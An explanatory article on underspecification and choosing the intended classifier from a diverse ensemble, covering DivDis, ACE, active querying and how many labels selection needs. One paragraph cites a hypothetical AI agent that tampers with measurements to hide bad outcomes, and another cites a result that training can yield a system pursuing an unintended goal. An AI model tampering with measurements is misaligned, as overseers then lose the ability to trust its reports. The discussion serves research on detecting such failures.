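# Selecting the intended hypothesis from a diverse ensemble

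## Why can the training data not decide which hypothesis was intended?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. In supervised learning, developers collect examples labeled with the correct category and adjust the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. Often several different rules match the labels equally well and differ only on new kinds of input, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. One remedy is to train a diverse ensemble, a group of classifiers that all fit the examples but disagree on other inputs, and then pick the one that follows the rule the developers intended. Picking it requires information that the training examples lack.

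Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method of this kind, DivDis, and illustrated the problem with an example about cows and camels. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that responds to the animal and one that responds only to the background both get every training picture right. Each of these rules is a hypothesis, meaning a rule from inputs to labels that a trained classifier may have learned, and the animal rule is the intended one. On a picture of a cow on sand, the animal classifier outputs "cow" and the background classifier outputs "camel", so the correct label for that one picture is enough to choose between them.

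Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain how one label can identify the correct hypothesis. A learner who thinks m hypotheses equally likely has log₂ m bits of uncertainty about which one holds. If only one of them predicts the label that the learner then observes, that label removes all of the uncertainty. With eight hypotheses, a single yes-or-no label can remove three bits in this way, although such labels remove at most one bit each on average. Even a million more labels on cows on grass would remove no uncertainty, since both hypotheses predict them.

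A classifier trained on chest X-rays can likewise learn the wrong feature. Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and many X-rays of patients who have it also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Lee and colleagues trained a standard classifier on a large public collection of chest X-rays and measured its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.904 for patients with a drain and 0.717 for patients without one, who are the ones still waiting for a diagnosis. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain only to 0.737.

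### The set of near-optimal hypotheses

The labelled training pictures are the source data. The target data are unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used, such as photographs of cows and camels on all sorts of ground. A source dataset has a complete correlation when an unintended feature predicts the label perfectly, as the ground does in the labelled cow and camel pictures. Milder correlations leave some counterexamples. Waterbirds, a common benchmark, consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and in 240 of its 4,795 training pictures the bird and background don't match. Many older methods give such exceptions extra weight. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions to make a harder version, Waterbirds-CC, which has none to reweight.

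To state the difficulty exactly, they define the ε-optimal set:

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

Here F is the collection of all rules the model can express, L(f) is the expected loss of rule f on inputs from the source distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. The set contains every rule that performs almost perfectly on source inputs, including those not in the training data.

Developers normally compare models on held-out data, meaning source examples kept back from training. This gives them almost no basis for choosing between rules in the ε-optimal set. Suppose there are two labels and the loss is the error rate. Two rules can differ on an input only if one of them is wrong there, and each is wrong on at most a share ε of source inputs, so they differ on at most a share 2ε. With ε = 0.01, a held-out set of 1,000 source pictures contains on average at most 20 on which the two rules differ,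 and their true accuracies are within one percentage point. If the correlation is complete and both rules are perfect, ε is zero and the held-out set contains no such pictures.

Collecting more source data does not help if the new data also fail to distinguish the hypotheses. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers developers who have data from several environments and look for features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. If the unintended features behave the same way in every environment, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about goals. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, and the training method does not favour any of the equally capable systems, it may produce a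 system that pursues the wrong goal afterwards. The theorem does not give a probability for this outcome. It also does not cover methods that favour one kind of system, but that preference would have to come from something other than the training feedback.

Models that perform almost equally well on held-out data can differ much more on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On held-out photographs from ImageNet, the collection that supplied the training data, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The lower average shows only that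 pixelated images are harder to classify, but the wider spread indicates underspecification, because the same training procedure produced models with quite different accuracy on those images. Held-out accuracy was also a poor predictor of which copies would do best on them.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from what they call structural failure. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and they may base that judgement on information absent from the photograph. The most accurate classifier on such source data has to use the ink, so held-out accuracy does rank the hypotheses, but it ranks the wrong one first. Lee and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem using points on a plane. They added random noise to the coordinate used by the intended rule, so that rule made some errors on source data while its rival made none.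 DivDis still found both rules. With heavier noise, though, the intended rule would no longer be near-optimal, and an ensemble whose members must all fit the source data closely could miss it.

### Why one trained model hides the ambiguity

Ordinary training returns one member of the near-optimal set, usually one that relies on whichever feature is easiest to learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to the gradient of the loss. Training changes a network's parameters in proportion to this gradient, which is very small on examples that the network already classifies well. Once the network can identify every cow in the training data by the green of the grass, training does very little to make it learn the animal's shape.

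For Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a classifier does worst. Standard training reached 7.0%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A classifier scores this low by following the background, which makes it wrong on nearly every picture where bird and background conflict.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that such a model is often confident about those pictures. A model that has learned the unintended feature also computes its confidence from that feature, so it can be confidently wrong where the feature misleads. A developer who looks for pictures on which a single model has low confidence may therefore never find the cow on sand. Two models with different rules would disagree about that picture, and the developer could find it by looking for disagreements.

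### Training heads that disagree

Methods such as DivDis and ACE create this disagreement during training. In DivDis, one shared network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and several small output layers, called heads, each turn that list into a label, so each head represents one hypothesis. Training lowers the sum of three quantities: every head's error on the source labels, the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the target data, and an optional penalty that stops a head from giving nearly every target picture the same label. Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are statistically independent. For two heads that each use both labels equally often, independence means disagreeing on half the target pictures. Lee and colleagues do not maximise disagreement, because a head could then output the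 exact opposite of another head on the target data while relying on the same feature. ACE, introduced in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), finds the target inputs on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently only on those inputs. The user sets a minimum for how often the hypotheses differ in the target data, so ACE does not rely on them differing on half of it.

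Training several networks separately and leaving their differences to chance works much less well than DivDis. Lee and colleagues trained two independent models on Waterbirds-CC and chose the better one with the same labelling procedure they used for DivDis. Its worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis with two heads. Both independent models had presumably learned to classify the background, so choosing between them could not produce a bird classifier.

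Selection means choosing one head using information that the source data lack. Lee and colleagues call this step disambiguation. It assumes that at least one head is close to the intended hypothesis, but Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that disagreement alone does not guarantee this. A large enough network can fit the source data and still label the target data in any way. With two labels, 1,000 target pictures have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, and a handful of heads covers almost none of them. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n target inputs there is always a set of 2n − 1 heads (1,999 for 1,000 pictures) in which every pair agrees on at most half the inputs and no head is right on more than half.

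The proof concerns a worst case, and trained networks do not learn rules at random. Their architecture and earlier training on other data make them favour some features, and the assumption holds when people also care about those features. Benoit and colleagues found that how well the favoured features match the intended ones varies a great deal between networks. They used oracle selection, which picks the best head using the full set of test labels, so mistakes in choosing a head did not affect their scores. Moving from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding heads did not recover the lost accuracy. With the second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five.

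### What can decide between the heads

If the ensemble contains a good head, outside information can help identify it. People can label some of the target pictures, chosen at random or because the heads disagree on them, and keep the head that matches the labels best. They can also inspect what each head relies on, for example with a heat map of the image regions that drive its output. Inspection can work even on source pictures where all heads give the same label.

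Researchers can also select the intended hypothesis using prior knowledge about how it must behave. Daniels and colleagues give an example in which an AI agent may tamper with measurements to hide a bad outcome but never tampers when the outcome is good. Wherever a head that tracks the measurements and a head that tracks the real outcome disagree, the real outcome must be bad. The intended head is the one that outputs "bad" on those inputs, and nobody has to label them. Few tasks come with such useful prior knowledge, so most research on selection uses labels.

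### A worked example with birds

In a hypothetical example, a developer has an ensemble of two heads and 1,000 unlabelled bird pictures from the setting where the ensemble will be used. The bird head responds mostly to the bird, and the background head responds mostly to the scenery. Each outputs either "waterbird" or "landbird". They agree on 500 pictures and disagree on the other 500, which are called disputed inputs. The bird head is right on 90% of the disputed inputs. It gets the rest wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a duck being half hidden in reeds.

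With only two labels available, exactly one head is right on each disputed picture. The bird head is therefore right on 450 of them and the background head on the remaining 50. On the 500 agreed pictures the heads are right together or wrong together. If both are right on 480 of these, the bird head's accuracy is (480 + 450) / 1,000 = 93%, and the background head's is (480 + 50) / 1,000 = 53%. The difference between the best head and the second best is the accuracy gap, written Δ:

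Δ = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

The 480 cancels, so the gap doesn't depend on how well the heads do on the pictures they agree on. In general, for two heads and two labels, the gap is Δ = d(2p − 1), where d is the share of pictures on which the heads disagree and p is the share of those on which the better head is right. If the heads disagreed on only 5% of the pictures and p stayed at 0.9, the gap would shrink to 0.04. On source data with a complete correlation, two heads that fit perfectly never disagree, so d = 0 and the gap is zero however good the bird head is.

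## Which inputs should be labelled, and how do the labels pick a head?

Labels on target pictures can show which head follows the intended rule only if the heads disagree about some of those pictures. In the bird example, they disagree on half of the pool of unlabelled target inputs that a person could label. Choosing pictures carefully can therefore save a good deal of human work. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to choose them, active querying and random querying.

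### Active and random querying

Active querying begins once training has finished. Each head makes a prediction for every input in the pool. With two labels, the prediction is a number between 0 and 1, such as the head's probability that the picture shows a waterbird. DivDis then scores each input x by how far apart the predictions are:

score(x) = Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, summed over all pairs of heads i and j

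Here fᵢ(x) is the prediction of head i. A person labels the m inputs with the highest scores, and DivDis returns the most accurate head on those inputs. Most of the experiments used two heads and 16 labels.

Suppose the bird head gives a picture of a duck on grass a waterbird probability of 0.98, and the background head gives it 0.03. The distance is 0.95, so the picture ranks near the top. A blurred picture with predictions of 0.60 and 0.45 has a distance of only 0.15, even though the heads output different labels. A third picture, with predictions of 0.97 and 0.55, has a distance of 0.42, even though both heads output "waterbird". The distance is largest when the heads disagree confidently. If the pool has few such pictures, some of the m labels may go to pictures on which the heads agree.

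Random querying draws the m inputs at random and then compares accuracies in the same way. Because the draw does not depend on the heads, people can label the inputs before training starts, and developers can reuse the labels if they retrain the ensemble. But many of the labels fall on inputs on which the heads agree. In one experiment, where each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, active querying needed one label to find the better head and random querying needed about 32. Lee and colleagues point out that if both procedures pick the same head, the final classifier is the same and only the amount of labelling differs.

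Random labels also give a fair estimate of how well the chosen head will do on target data, which labels on disputed inputs do not. In the bird example, the background head would score about 10% on disputed inputs, although it is right on 53% of the whole pool.

### Why agreed inputs cannot rank two heads

When two heads agree on a picture, as in the bird example, they are both right or both wrong, so labelling it doesn't change the difference between their numbers of correct answers. Only labelling a picture they disagree on can change that difference, and with two possible labels, each such picture changes it by one.

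The heads disagree on about eight of 16 pictures drawn at random from the bird pool. If they disagreed on only 5% of the pool, a random draw of 16 would contain 0.8 disputed pictures on average, and 44% of draws would contain none, leaving the heads tied. Active querying would find the disputed pictures first.

When there are three or more possible labels, labelling an input on which two heads agree still doesn't help rank them, and neither does labelling some of the inputs on which they disagree. For example, if one head outputs "cow", the other outputs "camel" and the animal is a horse, both are wrong.

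Labelling inputs on which the heads agree can still show whether either head is accurate. If the bird and background heads were both wrong on most of the pictures they agree on, someone who labelled only disputed pictures would not find out.

### Ensembles with more than two heads

Eight heads can split on an input in several ways. If k heads predict one label and 8 − k predict the other, with every prediction exactly 0 or 1, then k(8 − k) pairs of heads disagree. The table lists this count for each split, along with the average information in the label, assuming that each head is equally likely to be the intended one and that the intended head makes no mistakes.

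| Split of the eight heads | Disagreeing pairs | Average information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 15 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 6 | 12 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 7 | 7 | 0.54 |
| 0 and 8 | 0 | 0 |

A label on a 1–7 split rules out seven heads only if the lone head is the intended one, which has a one-in-eight chance. Otherwise it rules out one head. A label on an even split always rules out four, so the DivDis score is right to favour even splits.

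The last column equals vote entropy, a measure from query-by-committee, an older method in which several models vote on each input and a person labels the inputs with the most divided votes. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the formula as H = −Σ (v/C) log(v/C), where C is the number of models, v is the number of votes for a label, and the sum runs over the labels. With two labels, vote entropy and the count of disagreeing pairs rank the splits in the same order. Unlike both, the DivDis score also depends on how confident the heads are.

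Near-duplicate heads can distort all of these measures. Suppose six of the eight heads have learned the background and two have learned the bird. A clear picture of a duck on grass splits them 6–2 and scores 12. A picture of a half-hidden bird on a shoreline might split the background heads 3–3 and the bird heads 1–1, giving a 4–4 split that scores 16. The person would label the shoreline picture first, although the duck on grass is much better for telling the two rules apart.

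One remedy is to keep a single head from each group of similar ones. *REALITrees* (2026), which applies query-by-committee to decision trees that all fit the training data almost equally well, argues against this. It treats the number of similar trees that fit the data as evidence, so it keeps them all and gives more weight to trees with a better fit. This argument is much weaker when the correlation is complete, because all eight heads fit the source data and six of them may have learned the background only because it is easier to learn.

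### Choosing each query after the last answer

DivDis sorts the pool once and takes the highest-scoring pictures, which may all split the heads in the same way. Suppose heads 1 to 4 output "waterbird" on each of the top 16 pictures and heads 5 to 8 output "landbird". The first label leaves four heads tied, and the other 15 don't separate them. *Specific Emitter Identification via Active Learning* (2026), on recognising individual radio transmitters by their signals, warns of the same redundancy, since the most uncertain examples may all lie close together.

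Three well-chosen pictures can separate all eight heads:

| Picture | Heads that output "waterbird" | Heads that output "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| B | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| C | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

If the correct labels are "waterbird", "landbird" and "waterbird", only head 3 matches all of them. Each of the eight possible label sequences matches one head.

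A developer could pick these three pictures in advance by checking that their splits differ. Few pools contain such a set, so it usually helps to choose each picture after seeing the last label. Suppose only heads 1 to 4 remain after picture A is labelled. A picture on which only heads 1 and 2 output "waterbird" splits the full ensemble 2–6, so the fixed list ranks it below every even split. But it divides the four remaining heads in half, so it is an ideal picture to label next.

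Ruling out heads in this way assumes that the intended head is never wrong. The bird head errs on 10% of disputed pictures, so if the first picture were a half-hidden duck that it got wrong, it would be ruled out permanently. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, avoid this with Model Selector, which keeps a probability for each candidate classifier instead of ruling any out.

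Model Selector starts by giving every classifier the same probability of being the best. For each unlabelled input, it calculates how uncertain the choice of classifier would remain, on average, after a person labelled that input, and it requests the label that would leave the least uncertainty. It then multiplies the probability of every classifier that got the input right by 1 − ε and that of every classifier that got it wrong by ε, where ε is an assumed error rate for the best classifier, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With two heads, the first label on a picture they disagree on moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10 if ε = 0.1, but only to 60–40 if ε = 0.4. Okanovic and colleagues found that steps as large as the one to 90–10 can give too much weight to individual labels, and that a larger ε often works better.

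The probabilities affect only which inputs the person labels. Model Selector then returns the classifier with the highest accuracy on the labelled inputs, as DivDis does. In tests on more than 1,500 existing classifiers, it found the best one with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method.

### HappyFaces and the single question

The HappyFaces benchmark tests whether a system can reduce an ambiguity to one question that a person can answer. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so the labels could refer to the expression or to the text. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word. The system has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the text, without seeing a label for any image on which they conflict.

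Either rule could be the intended one, since some developers might want to recognise emotions and others to read text. Once a system has both classifiers, it can show a person a smiling face marked "SAD" and ask for the label. "Happy" selects the expression classifier and "sad" selects the text classifier. This answer determines how the system treats every later image whose expression and text conflict, so it is much more useful than one extra training example.

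The benchmark scores the two classifiers but does not test how to choose between them using labels. Its main variable is the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images on which expression and text conflict. A method's score is its two classifiers' average accuracy over all four combinations of expression and text, and a method that behaves mostly at random can reach 0.75. When the benchmark came out, the best method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%. DivDis did best near 50%, where the two features are statistically independent.

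A low mix rate makes active querying more valuable. At a mix rate of 10%, a person labelling random images would need ten on average to find one with a conflict, while a system with two good classifiers can find one immediately. But one label is enough only if the classifiers are nearly perfect on such images. In the bird example, one label on a randomly chosen disputed picture selects the background head 10% of the time.

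HappyFaces supplies all its unlabelled images at the start, but a deployed system often receives inputs one at a time. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) studies this situation for language models. Its method, Online LLM Picker, takes prompts as they arrive and requests annotations only for those most likely to show which model is best. It found the best or nearly the best model with up to 72% fewer annotations than competing methods.

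### Using the labels to retrain one model

Labels can also resolve an ambiguity without an ensemble. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained a single model on a few labelled examples, then asked for labels on the unlabelled examples where it was least confident. They added these to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process. For images, they used BiT, a network pretrained on a large, general collection of photographs.

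On Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, this method needed a fifth as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. With equal numbers of labels, its accuracy was 11 percentage points higher overall and 25 points higher on the pictures where bird and background conflict. The difference in labels needed was smaller on other tasks. Random choice needed 1.8 times as many labels as this method on wildlife camera photographs, 1.6 times as many on a task of spotting people among trees or buildings, and 1.3 times as many on Amazon reviews.

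The Waterbirds gain came from the choice of pictures. The model selected mismatched birds and backgrounds for labelling far more often than chance would predict, although it was given no information that backgrounds mattered. This seems to conflict with the argument in *Active Learning of Robust Models* that a model which has learned the wrong feature will be confident where that feature misleads. Pretraining may explain the difference. A pretrained network already represents both the bird and the background, so a mismatch can support conflicting predictions and lower the network's confidence. Networks that started from random weights gained nothing from selecting their own examples, and some did worse than with random selection.

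Tamkin and colleagues looked for the cause by testing how well a linear classifier could predict both bird type and background from the network's features. Before the network was trained on Waterbirds, the classifier identified the right combination out of four 40% of the time with pretrained features and 31% with random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference fits their explanation but is modest. Pretraining was also not always enough. On tissue slides and satellite images, which look quite unlike the photographs BiT was trained on, the method did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse.

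*Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) disputes the need for a trained model, reporting that networks with random weights can pick useful examples for the first round of labelling. This may be compatible with the result from Tamkin and colleagues, who studied data with misleading features or a shift between training and use, whereas the 2026 paper's claim concerns active learning in general.

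### Labels for choosing among finished models

More recently, *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea behind DivDis's score on much larger sets of candidates, using 26 selection tasks with more than 3,500 trained classifiers. One of the methods it compared, which closely resembles active querying in DivDis, repeatedly requests a label for the input on which the candidates disagree most and ranks the candidates by accuracy. The paper scored each method by how far its chosen model fell short of the best one, summed over the first 100 labels. By this measure, labelling the most disputed input beat labelling random inputs on only 12 of the 26 tasks. The 14 tasks on which it did worse include the tissue slides and satellite images on which Tamkin and colleagues' method also failed.

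With a hundred candidates, the most disputed input may separate the weak models from one another but give little evidence about which of the best two is better. DivDis usually has only two heads, so every input they disagree on helps to choose between them. The result is therefore weaker evidence against DivDis in its usual form than against DivDis with many heads.

Kay and colleagues propose CODA, which had the best result on 18 of the 26 tasks. It estimates how often each classifier confuses each category with each other category, so a label on one waterbird also changes the estimate for other waterbirds. It then selects for labelling the input whose label should reveal most about which classifier is best. When they kept these estimates but selected the most disputed input, as the simpler method does, the results were still good and occasionally better. The simpler method is therefore weak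 partly because it ranks candidates by a plain count of correct answers.

Before any labelling, CODA treats the combined prediction of all candidates as provisionally correct and rates each classifier by its agreement with that prediction. This could cause trouble in an ensemble like the one with six background heads, because the two bird heads would start with poor ratings for disagreeing with the majority, and the first labels would have to overcome them. The size of this effect is unknown, since none of the 26 tasks uses an ensemble diversified on completely correlated data.

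Developers who can label only a few examples also have to decide whether to use those labels for selection or add them to the training data. In *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote thousands of programs that train classifiers from a few labelled and many unlabelled examples. The agents often wrote a good program but could not identify it. Selecting by the score the agents had used as feedback lowered performance by as much as 47% compared with the best program available. Selection measures that need no labels worked on some tasks. Where they failed, using labels to choose a program could help more than using the same labels for training.

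### When no input in the pool separates the heads

Every method so far requires a pool with some inputs on which the heads disagree. Benoit and colleagues describe a pool by its spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the unintended rule gives the correct label. At a ratio of 1, cows always stand on grass in the target data too, and no label can distinguish a head that perfectly classifies the animal from one that perfectly classifies the background. DivDis would be unlikely to produce that pair, because the two heads would agree on the whole pool, and DivDis's training penalises heads whose predictions can be inferred from each other.

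If the pool is typical of the setting where the model will be used, the choice between two such heads may hardly matter. Lee and colleagues treat rules that agree on the entire pool as one rule. If two heads also agree on 1,000 fresh random inputs from that setting, a developer can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of such inputs, so their accuracies differ by less than 0.3 percentage points. The choice could still matter if the rare disputed inputs are the important ones, or if the setting later changes.

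The simplest remedy is to collect unlabelled pictures from other places, such as farms near a beach. A developer who suspects a particular feature can also make the missing input by pasting a cow onto sand or writing "SAD" across a smiling face. Learning theorists use "membership query" for a question about a constructed input and "pool query" for a question about an existing one.

Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares unlabeled pools with constructed queries for linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a flat boundary. The main result covers boundaries through the origin, where only an input's direction matters. A large enough pool can replace constructed queries with few extra labels if no flat boundary contains a positive share of the inputs and every range of directions, or the range exactly opposite, contains some inputs.

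If either condition fails, in some cases the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε with pool queries but log(1/ε) with constructed queries, where ε is the acceptable error rate. For an error rate of one in a thousand, 1/ε is 1,000 and log₂(1/ε) is about 10, ignoring constant factors. Unlimited unlabelled data does not help in these cases, because the informative inputs lie where the data almost never fall. Even when both conditions hold, in three or more dimensions no pool size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that meets them. Choosing between two finished heads is much easier than finding a boundary from scratch, since one informative input may settle the choice, but a pool can lack that input if it lies where the data almost never fall.

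Constructing an input on which the heads disagree does not require knowing what they have learned. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes searching a large image collection for a picture that two networks classify differently, or using an optimiser to adjust an image until the two networks confidently assign it to different categories. People then classify the image, and their answers show which network is closer to human judgement.

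The images must also be meaningful to the people who label them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generated 1,008 images, each intended to make two of four networks disagree, and every image did. Sixty people classified the images. Their answers were consistent with one another, so the images weren't unrecognisable, but none of the four networks matched those answers significantly more often than chance. Even reliable labels for all 1,008 images would have given a developer no good reason to prefer one network to another.

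## How many labels are needed?

In the bird example, the number of labels needed ranges from three to about 280, depending on which pictures people label and how sure the developer wants to be. Three labels on disputed pictures select the bird head 97% of the time. Lee and colleagues give a formula for random labels, under which 55 are enough to guarantee the right choice 95% of the time. Proving with certainty that the bird head is the more accurate one on all 1,000 pictures takes about 280 labels.

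### A guarantee for random labels

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far the average of a random sample can stray from the true average. Suppose a head has a true error rate l on the target data. People label m target inputs drawn independently at random, and the head's error rate on those inputs is l̂. The inequality limits the chance that l̂ misses l by more than some amount t:

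P(|l̂ − l| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

Now take an ensemble of N heads. If the best head has error rate l₁ and the second best has l₂, the accuracy gap is Δ = l₂ − l₁. Suppose every measured error rate is within Δ/2 of the true one. The best head's measured error is then at most l₁ + Δ/2, and every other head's is at least l₂ − Δ/2, which is the same number. So the best head comes out on top unless at least one measurement is off by Δ/2 or more. Putting t = Δ/2 into the inequality and adding up the chances for all N heads gives:

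P(wrong choice) ≤ 2N exp(−mΔ²/2)

The developer picks δ, the largest acceptable chance of a wrong choice, sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for m:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

The formula is correct, but the published proof describes wrong choices as a superset of the cases where some measurement is this far off, and the argument needs them to be a subset.

The bird example has N = 2 and Δ = 0.4. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2 × (1.386 + 2.996)/0.16 = 54.8, or 55 labels. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises the count only to 75. The size of the network and the number of categories do not affect the count, because the argument uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. The formula also requires Δ, which a developer seldom knows before collecting labels, so it is more useful for showing how the number of labels needed grows than for deciding in advance how many to collect.

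### Why three labels can be enough

If people label only disputed pictures, a direct calculation gives a much smaller number of labels. With one label on a randomly drawn disputed picture, the developer selects the bird head with probability 0.9. With three labels, the developer selects the bird head if it is right on at least two, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%. Five labels raise this to 99.1%. Four labels are no better than three if the developer breaks ties by tossing a coin.

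Most of the difference between 55 and three comes from the looseness of the bound and only a little from the choice of pictures:

| Calculation for the bird example | Labels for a 95% chance of the right choice |
|---|---|
| DivDis formula, random labels | 55 |
| Hoeffding's inequality applied to the difference between the heads, random labels | 38 |
| Direct calculation, random labels | 7 |
| Direct calculation, random disputed pictures | 3 |

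The DivDis formula treats each head's error rate separately, as if people labelled different pictures for each head. But both heads classify the same pictures, and a picture on which they agree cannot change which one ranks higher. Applying the inequality to the difference between their error rates accounts for this and reduces the number of labels needed to 38.

Hoeffding's inequality also has to hold for every pair of heads with the same gap, including harder cases such as two heads that disagree on every picture, with the better one right on only 70%. By direct calculation, even that case needs only about 15 labels, so the inequality itself is loose. For the actual bird and background heads, seven random labels are enough. Labelling only disputed pictures cuts that number by a little over half, because the heads agree on half the pool.

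Labeling only disputed pictures saves much more when disagreements are rare. If the heads disagreed on only 5% of the pictures, Δ would shrink to 0.04 and the formula would give 5,478 random labels, more than five times the size of the pool. By direct calculation, about 75 random labels would be enough, and so would three labels on disputed pictures, as before.

The figures for random labels don't apply to active querying, which labels the highest-scoring inputs rather than a random sample. The three-label calculation doesn't strictly apply either, because it assumes disputed pictures are drawn at random. The bird head is wrong on 50 disputed pictures, and if 16 of those had the highest scores, active querying with 16 labels would always select the background head.

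A developer who wants a guarantee can keep most of the saving by drawing at random from only the disputed pictures. The DivDis formula then applies with the gap measured on those pictures (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8) and gives 14 labels.

### How the count grows

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, according to both the formula and the direct calculation. In the next table, the heads still disagree on half the pool, but the better head becomes less reliable on the disputed pictures. The last two columns give the number of labels needed for a 95% chance of choosing the better head.

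| Better head right on disputed pictures | Gap Δ | DivDis formula, random labels | Direct calculation, disputed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 55 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 98 | 7 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 220 | 15 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 877 | about 67 |

The number of labels needed with active querying therefore depends on why the gap Δ is small. If the heads rarely disagree, a few labels are still enough to choose between them. If the better head is right only slightly more often than the other when they disagree, choosing which pictures to label helps little, unless the developer can find a kind of disputed picture on which that head is more reliable.

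The developer can also use the labels collected so far to decide when to stop. One simple rule is to label disputed pictures one at a time until one head leads by two correct answers. If the better head is right on 90% of disputed pictures, this rule selects it 98.8% of the time and uses 2.4 labels on average, which is more reliable than always using three labels and takes fewer of them. If the better head is right on only 60%, the rule selects it only 69% of the time, so the developer needs a larger lead when the heads may be similarly accurate on these pictures.

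All these calculations assume correct labels. If people's mistakes lean towards the wrong head, extra labels can make the wrong choice more certain.

The number of heads matters much less than the gap. N appears inside a logarithm in the formula, so doubling the ensemble always adds the same number of labels, about nine when Δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05. With those values, two heads need 55 labels, eight need 73, and 100 need 104.

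In practice, adding heads often shrinks the gap. If two of eight heads have both learned the bird rule and perform almost equally well, Δ is close to zero and the formula gives a very large number of labels, even though it hardly matters which of the two the developer picks. A more useful aim is to find any head whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the best. The same proof covers this, with the tolerance in place of Δ. For eight heads and a tolerance of 0.2, the formula gives 289 random labels.

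### Counts when the answers contain no errors

If the intended head never makes a mistake and people always label inputs correctly, the developer can discard any head that gets one label wrong. If there are two possible labels and the developer picks each input after seeing the last answer, so that every question splits the remaining heads in half, finding the intended head among N takes about log₂ N labels, which is three for eight heads and seven for 100.

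In the worst case, each answer rules out only one head, so the developer needs N − 1 labels. This happens when each disputed picture separates just one head from all the others. With eight such heads, the search can take seven labels, but it averages 4.4 if each head is equally likely to be the intended one.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves similar limits for a related problem. It studies systems in which a neural network recognises items such as handwritten digits and logical rules relate the network's outputs to one another. Several ways of matching outputs to digits can satisfy the same rules, and each label reveals the correct digit for one output. In the paper's example, there are four outputs and the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require two pairs of outputs to add up to 3 each. Eight matchings satisfy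 these rules. Two labels are enough to find the right one, fewer than log₂ 8 = 3, because each label has four possible values instead of two.

Even in the worst case, the number of labels needed is no more than the number of places where the candidates disagree, however many candidates there are. In a benchmark about driving scenes, at least 10,000 wrong matchings satisfied the rules, but all of them concerned the same 21 outputs, so 21 labels were sure to be enough. Takemura and colleagues tested a procedure that fixes the correct answer for one output at a time. It used all 21 labels on this benchmark, but only two on a digit task with 35 wrong matchings.

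Trained heads usually make some errors, so the log₂ N count is too optimistic for them. Suppose three even splits separate eight heads, and the intended head is right on 90% of disputed pictures. The chance that it agrees with all three labels is 0.9³, or 73%. The developer can instead label five different pictures for each split and keep the group of heads that agrees with most of the five labels. That takes 15 labels and finds the intended head 97.5% of the time, provided its mistakes are independent of one another.

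### Counts measured with DivDis

With two heads, log₂ N and N − 1 both equal one. In Lee and colleagues' task pairing digits with vehicles, active querying needed only one label, while random querying needed about 32.

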